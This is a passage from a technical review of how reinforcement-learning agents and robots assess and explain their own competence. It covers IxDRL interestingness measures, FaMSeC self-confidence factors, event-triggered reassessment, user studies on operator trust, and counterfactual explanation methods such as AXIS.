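Confidence was negative in all three groups where the agent won tanks and positive everywhere else. In the replays, the tanks mostly wandered about, so the agent had apparently never learned what to do with them. The 36% success rate would not have shown this gap, and more training with tanks is an obvious response.

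Confidence did not generally separate success from failure. The group in which Marines either took an undefended target or died averaged 0.31, close to the 0.36 of the group that won with Banshees. Riskiness added almost no information beyond Confidence, since the two measures' averages across the seven groups had a correlation of 0.998.

### Which features drive a measure

To find out what caused a low score at a given moment, the researchers described each moment of the StarCraft runs with 529 features that a person can understand, such as the distance to the Command Center, the health of each army and the orders to each type of unit. They trained a simpler model, built from small decision trees, to predict each measure from these features, then applied SHAP, a method from game theory that gives each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. *A Survey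 of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists IxDRL as one of six works that use SHAP to explain a whole policy.

Suppose the average prediction for Confidence is 0.6, but for one moment it is 0.1, and only two features matter. Knowing only that the aircraft have turned round lowers the prediction to 0.4. Knowing only that the ground troops have a new target lowers it to 0.5. The turn contributes −0.2 if it is considered first and −0.4 if it is considered second, an average of −0.3. The new target contributes −0.1 or −0.3, an average of −0.2. The two averages add up to the whole difference of −0.5. With more features, SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

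Across all runs, the agent's Value depended most on its distance from the Command Center and the enemy, the health of both armies, and whether it was attacking the Command Center. Value was higher when the agent's army was healthy and the enemy's was weak. A designer can check these relationships against common sense, and the agent seems to have learned sensible priorities.

The researchers used the interquartile range to find individual moments with unusually high or low scores. One was a sudden drop in Confidence about the Banshees, around step 85 of one run. The agent's Confidence about them is normally high, and it sends them straight at the Command Center. This time they turned away while the ground troops began to attack enemy Marauders, and the SHAP values pointed to the same changes. After watching the replay, the researchers concluded that the Banshees had gone to help the ground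 troops.

They suggest that an operator could tell the agent to keep its ground troops out of fights when it has aircraft, or that a designer could change the reward to encourage this. Either change might help, but the drop in Confidence doesn't show that it would. Confidence can also drop because attacking and helping are both reasonable, and neither paper compares the results of runs with such drops to those of runs without them.

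Another limitation is that SHAP explains the simpler model, which only approximates the measure. A feature can also predict a low score without causing it. The researchers checked the simpler model on a random fifth of the steps. Most of those steps have near-identical neighbours in the training data, so the check was easier than a test on new runs would have been.

Even so, the models for Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity were too inaccurate to use, probably because these measures depend on several steps and the features describe only one step. These two measures are meant to detect unexpected events, so at present the toolkit can flag such an event but can't give the operator the reason.

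### Measuring the stakes

Several other groups have worked on the problem that Riskiness should solve, finding the moments when a choice matters. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the stakes directly. The criticality of a moment is

(expected reward under the policy) − (expected reward if the next n actions are random).

If an agent can expect 10 points from following its policy but only 4 after three random actions, criticality is 6 points for n = 3. Criticality is in the units of the task, so an operator can judge whether the loss is large. But calculating it takes many simulations from the same starting point, which is too slow during a task.

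Grushin and colleagues therefore used a quick substitute, based on the gap between the most likely and least likely actions, and checked it against the real stakes in advance. For each level of the substitute, they calculated a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent could take while keeping the expected loss within a user's limit, with about 95% confidence. In the shooting game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins, so an operator who watched only those moments might prevent nearly half the losses.

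The substitute was only weakly related to the real stakes. In Pong, one agent won almost every game by close to the maximum score, yet its action probabilities made some situations look less important than they were. A skilled agent's action probabilities are therefore not necessarily a good guide to danger. Researchers could check IxDRL's Riskiness the same way, at least in a simulator.

Recent work on other agents links important decisions to spread-out action probabilities, the opposite of the pattern Riskiness is based on. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied language-model agents that search the web for answers. At 294 points in 70 tasks, it sampled new actions from the agent's policy and recorded how much the final result varied. The choice of action made almost no difference at more than half the points and a large difference at about 10%. Entropy was higher at the important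 points, where Riskiness would be low. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly uses disagreement among a robot's candidate actions as a sign of a critical moment, such as just before it grasps an object.

The two definitions count different mistakes. A robot at a cliff edge that always steps back never draws the fatal step from its own policy, so its choice has no effect on the result under Shen and colleagues' definition. Under Grushin and colleagues' definition, the stakes are high because random actions would include the fatal step. An operator worried about the agent's indecision should watch the moments when it wavers. An operator worried about a faulty motor, or about taking the controls herself, should watch the moments when few actions are safe.

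### Targets of curiosity without a test of curiosity

The 2022 and 2023 papers say that a competency-aware system should model the situations that would make an operator curious, where she has a knowledge gap and needs more information. They argue that these situations are opportunities for self-explanation, a feedback request or counterfactual reasoning, which SRI developed in a separate system. In practice, the toolkit looks for unusual scores in the agent's record. These scores may indicate gaps in the agent's knowledge, but it is an assumption that they also indicate gaps in the operator's understanding.

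Both papers state that they include no user study. None of the three agents asked a person for help. Sequeira and Gervasio say the toolkit is for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and that alerts for ordinary operators would come later.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) show why the missing test matters. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People shown a video of a similar moment from the agent's training were right 53.0% of the time, and this was the only one of four explanation methods that beat chance for the tested goals. People shown a map of the parts of the screen that most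 influenced the agent were right 22.5% of the time.

That map and SHAP both show which inputs mattered, but IxDRL's features have names, which may make them easier for a person to interpret. How easy people found an explanation to understand did not correlate with their accuracy, so a researcher's impression that a SHAP chart makes sense is little evidence that it would help an operator.

Researchers could test the curiosity claim directly by letting operators stop recorded runs whenever they wanted to ask why, then checking which of the seven measures best predicted the stops. No such study seems to have appeared since 2023. In SRI's 2026 interview *Pedro Sequeira*, the toolkit's lead author describes work on a different part of the problem, models that infer people's goals and predict their next actions.

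## Robots that estimate their chance of success and revise it on the way

With Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework developed mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder, an agent can estimate whether it will finish a job to the operator's satisfaction. IxDRL's seven measures can identify an odd moment but do not provide this estimate. In FaMSeC, as Israelsen and colleagues describe it, an agent compares the results it expects with a standard that a person has set, and also assesses the parts of its own decision-making that produced the expectation. Researchers have since added a way to revise the estimate during a task and have tested the agent's self-confidence reports on operators.

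### Five factors instead of one probability

"Factorized" means that the framework splits confidence into separate factors. The table applies them to the doughnut truck that must avoid a motorcycle gang.

| Factor | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | A longer route or a tighter deadline | Tested in simulation, on a live robot and with operators |
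| Solver quality | How well the agent's planning method works compared with a trusted one | Too little computing time for a large road network | Tested in simulation and with operators |
| Model quality | How well the agent's predictions match its observations | A gang that moves differently from the one in the model | Tested in simulation and on a live robot |
| Alignment quality | Whether the agent has turned the user's wishes into the right task | Vague instructions about which roads to avoid | Proposed only |
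| Past experience | How earlier attempts at similar tasks went | Several captures on the same roads | Proposed only |

A single probability of success doesn't show the margin by which an agent is likely to succeed. A truck with a 90% chance of arriving on time may usually arrive with only seconds to spare, so a small error in its model could turn most of those successes into failures. Engineers have more confidence in a design when its margins are large and the uncertainties are small, and Israelsen and colleagues want an agent's confidence to work the same way.

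A single probability also doesn't show why a robot is likely to fail. In one simulated road network, the truck's planner had not finished computing its policy, and every simulated run fell short of the standard, so the outcome assessment was −1, the lowest possible score. The forecast was correct, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the truck needed more time to plan. In another network, the roads were the problem. The truck had the best possible policy but still scored below zero because the gang caught it slightly more often than it arrived.

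The factors also depend on one another. A good outcome assessment means little if the solver is poor, and neither score is reliable if the model is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues suggest either reporting the factors side by side or using the lowest score as a summary, but they have not settled on a method.

### Scoring outcomes against a standard

To assess outcomes, the agent simulates the task many times and records a result z for each run, where higher is better. The user sets a minimum acceptable result, z*. The agent then calculates its average gain above the standard and its average shortfall below it:

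G = (1/N) Σ max(0, zᵢ − z*)

L = (1/N) Σ max(0, z* − zᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs. In its simplest form, the score is

outcome assessment = (G − L) / (G + L).

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run beats it. The ratio G/L comes from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments by their gains and losses relative to a target.

Suppose a nurse needs medicines within 60 seconds and the hospital robot simulates ten trips through the main corridor. Nine take 58 seconds and one takes 102. The nine trips that finish 2 seconds early give G = 18/10 = 1.8, and the one that finishes 42 seconds late gives L = 42/10 = 4.2. The score is (1.8 − 4.2)/(1.8 + 4.2) = −0.4, even though the robot arrives on time in 90% of the runs. The table shows other cases.

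| Simulated arrival times | Share on time | Outcome assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 58 s in nine runs, 102 s in one | 90% | −0.40 |
| 40 s in six runs, 65 s in four | 60% | 0.71 |
| 59 s in five runs, 61 s in five | 50% | 0 |
| 10 s in five runs, 110 s in five | 50% | 0 |
| 59 s in all ten runs | 100% | 1 |

In the first two rows, the route more likely to succeed has the lower score. The nurse should prefer the second route if a long delay is much worse than a short one, but the first if the medicines are useless after 60 seconds. For yes-or-no outcomes like the latter, Israelsen and colleagues recommend a version of the score that counts each success or failure as 1, whatever its size. The score is then the share of successes minus the share of failures, which is 0.8 for the first route and 0.2 for the second.

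Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the third and fourth rows, where a small gamble and a large one get the same score. The last row is a bigger problem for their argument about margins. When no simulated run fails, L is zero and G cancels out, so a robot that always arrives one second early scores the same as one that always arrives 50 seconds early. If the nurse shortens the deadline to 55 seconds, the last row's score falls from 1 to −1. The researchers also suggest calculating the score for several standards, which would reveal this drop. An agent could also vary the assumptions of its simulation to see how its chances would change.

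Running only a few simulations adds to the problem. A robot that is late on one trip in ten has a 35% chance of being on time in all ten simulated trips, which would give it a perfect score of 1. The navigation experiments described below used ten simulations per assessment.

Many tasks have outcomes that can't be measured in the same unit, so generalised outcome assessment lets the user rank them. For example, a nurse whose robot delivers medicines might give 0 to lost medicines, 1 to a late delivery, 2 to an on-time delivery, and 3 to an on-time delivery that also keeps the robot out of the busy corridor. Her standard is 2, the lowest rank she accepts. An outcome at the standard counts as a gain of 1, and each rank above it adds another 1.

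If the simulated probabilities of the four outcomes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then G = 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 and L = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. The score is 0.7/1.5 = 0.47. The method is convenient, but it treats every step in the ranking as equal, so in this example losing the medicines counts as only twice as bad as delivering them late.

### Comparing the planner with a better one

A robot often can't compute the best policy in the time it has, so it uses an approximate one. The solver quality score compares the rewards from this policy with those from a trusted planner that is too slow to use during a task. A score of 1 means the two are about equally good, 0 means the robot's planner is much worse, and 2 means it is much better.

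To avoid running the trusted planner for every new delivery, Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict its results on other road networks. The truck can then compare its own simulated rewards with those predicted for the trusted planner.

They first tested the score by running both planners directly. On a network with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead matched a trusted planner that looked 9 steps ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. A planner that works well on a small network may therefore be inadequate on a large one, and a dispatcher could use the score to detect this before the truck leaves.

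Looking further ahead did not always help, though. On the larger network, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues think planners that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead may have done worse because they predicted the gang and hesitated, which lost them points at every step.

### Reassessing when predictions fail

The robot that changed its destination after seeing unexpected craters used event-triggered reassessment, which reruns the simulations only when the surprise index is low. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* sets out the general algorithm:

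1. Before leaving, the robot simulates the task and stores a prediction for each time step.
2. It scores the simulated outcomes against the operator's standard and reports the result.
3. At each step of the real task, it compares its observations with the stored prediction. It calculates a surprise index for each quantity on a list that the designer has chosen, such as its position along each axis, and keeps the lowest. This is the model quality assessment.
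4. If the lowest index is above the threshold, the robot carries on and keeps its current estimate.
5. If the index is below the threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, replaces the stored predictions, and reports a new outcome assessment.

The experiments used normal distributions to predict position, so the surprise index is the probability of an error at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, an error of 1 metre gives an index of 0.32, and an error of 1.96 metres lowers it to 0.05. A robot that should be moving at 0.2 metres a second could therefore stand still for almost ten seconds before the alarm went off.

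The researchers set a minimum spread of 1 metre in their simulations because the world model, the simulation in which the robot predicts its own future, could otherwise understate the uncertainty in the robot's position. The minimum also limits false alarms. Even if the model's predictions are exactly right, a robot that monitors three independent quantities with a threshold of 0.05 will find at least one below the threshold on 14% of checks. With one check a second, it would reassess itself needlessly about every seven seconds.

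### Savings over constant reassessment

In the main simulation, a wheeled robot had to cross a 4 by 10 metre area in at most 60 seconds of driving. It first met a rough patch that halved its speed, then a wall across its path. It did not know about either in advance, but could add them to its world model once its sensor detected them. The robot could not plan a way around the wall by itself.

Checking the surprise index took 0.003 seconds on average, and a full reassessment took 46.17 seconds. Reassessing every second during a 60-second drive would take 46 minutes of computing. Assessing once before departure and once at each of the two obstacles, while checking the index every second, would take 2 minutes and 19 seconds, or 95% less.

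The saving depends on the threshold. The researchers tried seven, from 0, which never triggers a reassessment, to 1, which triggers one almost constantly. Higher thresholds made the confidence reports more accurate (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error) but took more of the robot's time (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers preferred thresholds close to zero. They suggest a higher one for a Mars rover, which should catch problems early, than for a food delivery robot, which should avoid needless delays.

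"Accurate" here means close to the estimates from constant reassessment, which the researchers used as the baseline for calculating error. Both methods used the same world model. The experiment shows that a robot can approximate constant reassessment with much less computation, but not how closely either estimate matches the robot's real success rate.

Excluding the 46-second pauses from the driving time also makes the method look better than it is. A hospital robot that stops for 46 seconds to reassess itself has used most of a 60-second allowance.

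The live tests used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, on a drive of about 4 metres in a laboratory. In one condition, it drove over sandbags that were in its world model. In another, the same kind of sandbags were missing from the model, and in the last, a cardboard box appeared in its path. Over 20 runs per condition, model quality was significantly lower for the unexpected sandbags and the box than for the expected sandbags, as it had been for similar conditions in simulation. The low scores therefore depended on whether the robot had predicted the rough ground, not on the roughness alone.

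Reassessment can also raise a robot's confidence. In an earlier simulation, Conlon and colleagues added obstacles at the tenth step and removed them at the thirtieth, or did the reverse. Over 100 runs of each kind, the robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. An operator needs both kinds of report to know when to step in and when the robot can safely work alone again.

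### From the report to the controls

A robot's level of autonomy is how much it does without a person's control. In a demonstration of event-triggered reassessment, the Jackal had two levels. It could drive itself, or a supervisor could steer it with a games controller while watching video from its camera.

The robot set out with high confidence that it would reach its goal within 100 seconds. A box then blocked its path, and the robot stopped. As its actual position fell further behind the predicted one, the surprise index dropped below 0.05. The robot ran its simulations again with the box included and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor took over, steered it around the box and returned control. The robot reassessed its chances again and reported "very good confidence", and the supervisor let it finish the trip by itself.

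The researchers ran this ten times with different routes. The runs show that the parts work together on a real robot, but not that the reports improve an operator's decisions. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked and could also have seen from the video that a box was in the way. Reports would be more useful when the obstacle is harder to see, or when the robot can still move but will probably arrive late.

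### Whether reports help operators

Israelsen and colleagues describe a better test of decisions, in which 255 people acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. Each person approved or cancelled possible deliveries after seeing maps of them. They earned money for successful deliveries, but paid a large penalty if the gang caught the truck and a small one for cancelling. Those who saw reports on both the outcome and the solver's quality completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups, including one that saw no reports. They also trusted the truck slightly more.

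Dispatchers can only approve or cancel, but many operators can take control partway through. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people to guide a simulated robot past obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself, or abort the mission. Before some trips, the robot reported its confidence in words from "very bad" to "very good". These reports were based on 100 simulations of the trip for one group and were random for another.

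Failures were significantly less common with informed reports than with none. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), although its test statistic and sample size imply about 0.15. Both values are smaller than the effect size for the robot's actual driving skill, 0.35.

People also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so fewer failures don't necessarily mean more successes. The payment rules encouraged aborting. Participants started each trip with five points and lost all of them for a failure, three for aborting and 0.1 for every move by hand. Aborting left them with two points, so letting the robot drive was worth more on average only if its chance of success was above 40%. To apply this rule, participants needed to know that probability, but the report gave them a label that also depended on the size of the gains and losses.

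The reports had little effect on trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with informed reports, but neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Both ratings were about one standard deviation higher for a robot that drove well than for one that often moved at random.

People's choices changed more than their stated trust. Conlon and colleagues measured these with

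control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves).

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. People let the robot do significantly more of the driving when it reported "good" or "very good" confidence than when it reported "bad" or "very bad". This is the desired result when the reports are informed. A general rise in trust would have been worse, because it would have encouraged people to rely on the robot for trips it was likely to fail.

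But people also tended to follow wrong reports. Someone who read a random "very good" was inclined to let the robot drive, even if it was likely to fail. A bad self-assessment may therefore do more harm than none, at least until operators learn to distrust it. The tasks were too short to give people much chance to learn that the reports were worthless, and operators who work with a robot for months might become more sceptical.

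Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, ran another user study that compared FaMSeC reports with random ones, and Israelsen and colleagues describe its findings as similar. Israelsen and colleagues also describe the findings of the demonstration with the box as similar, but that demonstration had only one supervisor, who helped to build the system, so its evidence is not comparable to that of a user study.

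None of this shows that operators understood the robot's limits. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) treats the robot's self-assessment, its communication of the result, and the person's understanding as separate stages. An operator who takes over whenever the robot reports "bad" may drive more safely without knowing whether the problem is a crater or a poor planner.

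### Confidence in a wrong model

All these confidence scores come from the robot's simulations of its own future. If its world model leaves out a locked door, every simulated trip may end on time, and the robot will set out with a score of 1. More simulations would not help, because the door would be missing from all of them. Israelsen and colleagues compare this overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

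Like the simulated car that could not recognise ambulances, the robot can't detect an error that doesn't affect anything it monitors. If it monitors only its position, its model quality will stay high even when the cooling in its vaccine compartment fails, and it will deliver a spoiled vaccine. Even an error that shows up in the observations may be detected too late to help. For example, the robot won't observe that the door is locked until it gets there.

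Detecting a mismatch doesn't correct the model either. In the live tests, the obstacles had printed tags that the camera could read, so the robot could add them to its simulation. If a glass panel that the camera couldn't detect blocked its way instead, the robot would stop, the surprise index would fall, and the robot would simulate the rest of the trip from its current position. The simulation wouldn't include the panel, so the robot would again predict a clear run and report high confidence. This could repeat until too little time was left to meet the deadline. Repeated alarms with no change in confidence would be a useful warning that the model is missing something, but the published algorithm doesn't check for them.

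A robot can misjudge even an obstacle that it detects. A cardboard box may be the same size as a concrete block but much easier to drive over. One suggestion from the research on event-triggered reassessment is that a human operator could supply what the sensors miss, adding information to the world model as well as serving as a backup driver.

Another approach is to train a second model to correct the robot's first estimate. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich tested this in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, using a simulated navigation task and a manipulation task with a Sawyer robot. The second model improved calibration as much as standard rescaling methods. It also achieved high discrimination when the first model's was much lower, which rescaling alone can't do.

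### Asking a person and remembering the answer

A robot can also ask someone else how well it is doing. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) designed such a request for a robot that searches an office building for people. They were concerned that image-recognition networks are often overconfident in unfamiliar places, so the robot first checks whether it recognizes the place.

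A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the robot measures the distance d to the most similar place in its memory. It then calculates

P(known) = exp(−d² / S²),

where S sets how quickly familiarity falls with distance. The researchers chose S using a large collection of photographs of places, so that a typical photograph and its nearest neighbour would give a probability of about 0.5. At twice the distance that gives 0.5, the probability is only 0.06.

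If the probability that a place is familiar is below a threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer with the image. Otherwise, it uses the answer it stored for the most similar place.

The researchers demonstrated this on images that a robot recorded while driving through a building. The system started with an empty memory, so it asked a person for feedback. The person answered that the system was competent, because it could easily detect people standing in the corridor. The system applied this answer to the other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory, it asked once more and learned that it was not competent, because desks and chairs partly hid the people there. On a second trip along the same route, it needed no feedback and could have asked for help finding people in the laboratory.

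A second version starts with an expert's statements, for example that the robot is not competent in nature. It combines image similarity with word similarity, so it can predict that the robot may do badly in a park even if the robot has never been to one.

In both versions, the judgement of competence comes from outside the robot, and a simulation with a wrong model can't provide that outside judgement. But the robot assumes that it will do equally well in places that look alike. If it has learned that it is competent in a corridor where everyone is standing, it may assume the same in a similar corridor where a patient has fallen behind a trolley, and so not ask for help.

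## Agents that answer what-if questions about their own behaviour

If a robot reports a 5% chance of success, its operator knows to expect a failure but not what to change. She needs to know how that chance would differ if, say, a door were open or the robot tried another method. Some agents can estimate this using a model of their own competence or a simulator. People can ask a language model directly how its behaviour would change, although its answer may be wrong.

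### The contrast in a "why" question

Suppose a hospital robot takes the service lift because the pharmacy has an urgent order and the main lift is not working. If a nurse asks why it took the service lift, the useful reason depends on what she expected it to do instead. She needs to hear about the main lift if she expected the robot to take it, and about the pharmacy's order if she expected the robot to stay on the ward. Winikoff (2026) notes in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that people often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another, and sometimes leave the alternative unsaid. The thing the agent did is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

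A what-if question, or counterfactual, is about something that did not happen, such as whether a robot that took the service lift would have arrived on time by the main lift. The answer often helps explain the robot's choice by comparing it with the alternative. If the main lift would have made the robot ten minutes late, that explains why it chose the service lift.

The alternative an agent should consider depends on whether it has detected a gap in its own knowledge or in its operator's. If one of the agent's checks on its own abilities fails, it can compare its situation with one in which the check succeeds. If the operator expected something else, the best comparison is with what she expected. The agent can also use SRI's interestingness measures to choose a moment and a score to vary, for example when Confidence suddenly drops.

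Contrastive questions also allow shorter explanations. In Winikoff's example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it took the card has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office, where the agent could also have got coffee. An explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. The method leaves out reasons that do not affect the choice between the two cards. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

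### Recomputing the chance of success

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe a simulated robot that sets a table with nine coloured blocks. It has to bring the blocks to the centre, turn over any that are upside down, separate those that touch, and put each in its place. Assumption-alignment tracking works in four steps:

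1. The designers list the assumptions that the robot's programs rely on, and write a checker for each one that uses sensor data to judge whether it holds.
2. The checkers run throughout the task and produce a list of results.
3. A model trained on earlier attempts converts this list into a probability of success.
4. The robot changes one or more results in the list and runs the model again.

The model learned from 47 attempts. On 19 other attempts, it had an AUROC of 0.916 and an average calibration error of 8.6%. The table shows two moments from one attempt.

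| Time step | Violated assumption | Chance of success | Chance if the assumption held |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | "Setup grippable" | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| About 11 | "Scatter reachable" | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The robot inserts these numbers and names into fixed sentences that an operator would struggle to understand. "Setup grippable" presumably means that the robot can grip the blocks it needs to place. A clearer message would be: "I will probably fail, because I cannot grip the blocks I need to place. If I could, my chance of success would be about 75% instead of 5%." This would tell the operator which problem to fix first. By the second moment, fixing the remaining problem would add only 15 percentage points, so she might leave the robot alone.

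The robot's what-if estimate of 0.75 matched its actual estimate a few steps later, when the paper says it could grip the blocks, although the message printed at that point still lists the assumption as violated. Both estimates come from the same model, so the match shows that the model is consistent but not that the robot would succeed three times out of four.

The model also learns only which check results tend to accompany success, so changing one result in its input may not predict the effect of changing that condition in the world. Suppose that on nights when a ward's door is locked, the lift is also switched off. A hospital robot whose checkers cover the door but not the lift will learn that it usually fails when the door is locked. It may then report that unlocking the door would raise its chance of success from 10% to 90%, even though it would still be stuck at the lift.

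The robot also has to test some problems together. If it can neither reach nor grip a block, for example, fixing only one of these problems might not change its estimate. At time step 6, five assumptions were violated. Testing each one separately takes five calculations, while testing every combination takes 31.

Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, although they had designed the checkers and knew what the names meant. They say a user study should follow. An operator would probably benefit most from knowing which changes she can make herself, but the fixed sentences do not distinguish these from changes that nobody can make.

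### Proposing another method after a fault

A robot can also vary its own plan. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Tufts University that lets a wheeled, one-armed Fetch robot discuss its chances of success with a person and suggest an alternative plan.

The robot records how often each of its actions succeeds. It estimates its chance of completing a plan by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If driving to an object always works, and positioning and closing the gripper each work 98% of the time, the estimate is 1 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96. If the gripper never closes, the estimate is 0. This method assumes that the steps are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true.

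The robot keeps separate success rates for normal operation, a power failure, a badly jammed gripper and a slightly jammed gripper. It compares its last few results with each set of rates and uses the set that fits best. In one demonstration, it estimated its chance of grabbing part of a gearbox at 0.99. The researchers then jammed the gripper without telling it. After it failed to grasp a screw, it lowered that estimate to 0, although it had not tried to grab the gearbox part since the jam. Its estimate for driving to a gear stayed at 1.

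When a person told the robot to pick up a container for parts, the robot compared this plan with others that had the same result. It replied that it did not think it could pick the container up but could scoop it, and then scooped it, although scooping is normally the less reliable method. Similarly, when the gripper was only slightly jammed and the person asked for a gear, the robot chose the large gear, which is normally harder to grab than the small one.

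This works well for faults the robot has encountered before. With a new fault, the robot may notice that its results are unusual but lack suitable success rates for actions it has not yet tried.

The researchers showed 20 people videos of five responses to a jammed gripper, and measured trust on a seven-point scale.

| Robot's response | Did it lift the container? | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and gives no message | No | 2.33 |
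| Fails and reports the failure | No | 2.73 |
| Fails and reports that its gripper is jammed | No | 3.82 |
| Reports beforehand that it can't pick it up, then scoops when told to | Yes | 4.01 |
| Proposes scooping and does it | Yes | 4.53 |

People trusted each of the last three responses significantly more than either of the first two, but trust did not differ significantly among the last three. The scores for the last two combine the effects of communication and success. Comparing the second and third is fairer, because both robots failed and only one gave the reason. Everyone saw the silent failure first, which may have affected its score.

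People ranked the robot that proposed scooping highest for ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding. But it started scooping without waiting for an answer. If the container had held loose screws, an operator might have wanted time to object.

### Generating a similar situation with a different outcome

A StarCraft II agent sees a map with thousands of details, far more than the table-setting robot's short list of assumptions to vary. If an operator wants to know what would raise the agent's Value or lower its Riskiness, changing details at random would mostly produce impossible maps. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained at SRI to generate maps that are possible.

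The network compresses each situation into a short list of numbers, called a latent code. It learns to use this code to reconstruct the situation and to predict the agent's Value, Confidence and Riskiness. Its training data came from 1,000 recorded games. To find a counterfactual, the program changes the code and converts it back into a map.

Yeh and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest takes the closest recorded situation in which the score is different enough. Another starts from the original code and moves towards the code of that recorded situation, stopping as soon as the predicted score has changed enough. The last repeatedly changes the code z in the direction that most increases or decreases the predicted score y:

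z ← z + sλ∇y(z).

Here s is 1 to raise the score and −1 to lower it, λ sets the step size, and ∇y(z) is the direction in which y rises fastest. After each step, the program adjusts the code to make the map more plausible. To estimate plausibility, it has the network compress and reconstruct the map again and measures the error, which is smaller for familiar maps than for strange ones.

In one example, the agent's Value was low, and adding another building for it to capture raised the predicted Value. Captured buildings provide reinforcements, so the operator could check whether the increase made sense.

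The table gives the results for StarCraft II over 600 queries per method. Confidence and Riskiness had to change by 0.5 on their scale from −1 to 1, and Value by two standard deviations. The difference score is roughly the number of map details that changed.

| Method | Difference from the original | Anomaly score | Queries with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest recorded situation | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
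| Move towards the recorded situation | 1,235 | 30.4 | 67% |
| Follow the predicted score | 83 | 33.7 | 97% |

Following the predicted score keeps the situation much closer to the original, which makes it easier to see what matters, but the results are somewhat less realistic. A separate test for errors such as half-drawn units flagged 46 of this method's maps. Training the network to reconstruct maps first and to predict scores only afterwards raised that number to 107 and lowered the share of valid results to 81%.

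However, "valid" here means that the network predicts a different score. The researchers did not place the agent in the new situation to measure its actual score. The network's mean squared error on recorded situations was under 0.1, so its typical error could be as high as 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), while the required change is only 0.5. Searching for a high prediction may also turn up maps whose scores the network predicts incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues did not test the counterfactuals on people, and they say that their usefulness has yet to be tested.

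### Questioning a driving simulator

Running the changed situation in a simulator avoids relying on a learned prediction. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses what to simulate and explains the behaviour of a self-driving car that a separate planning program controls.

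If a user asks why car 0 moved to the left lane, AXIS gives the language model a written description of the traffic. The model can then add or remove a vehicle, change how one acts, or look up what one was doing at a given time. It might first keep car 0 in its lane and find that the car has to slow down. It might then remove car 1 and find that car 0 no longer changes lanes, while removing car 2 makes no difference. The model concludes that car 0 moved because car 1 had cut in front of it. It can run up to ten rounds of queries before writing the final explanation, and used about five on average.

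The researchers tested AXIS in ten traffic scenarios with five language models. For comparison, each model also wrote an explanation from the description alone. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations in place of humans. It rated their correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's explanation, and used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action.

| Model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predictions, alone → AXIS | Action predictions, alone → AXIS |
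|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, by between 7% and 20%. Goal predictions improved for four models, but action predictions got worse for three. Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. The standard errors for these percentages are about 10 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

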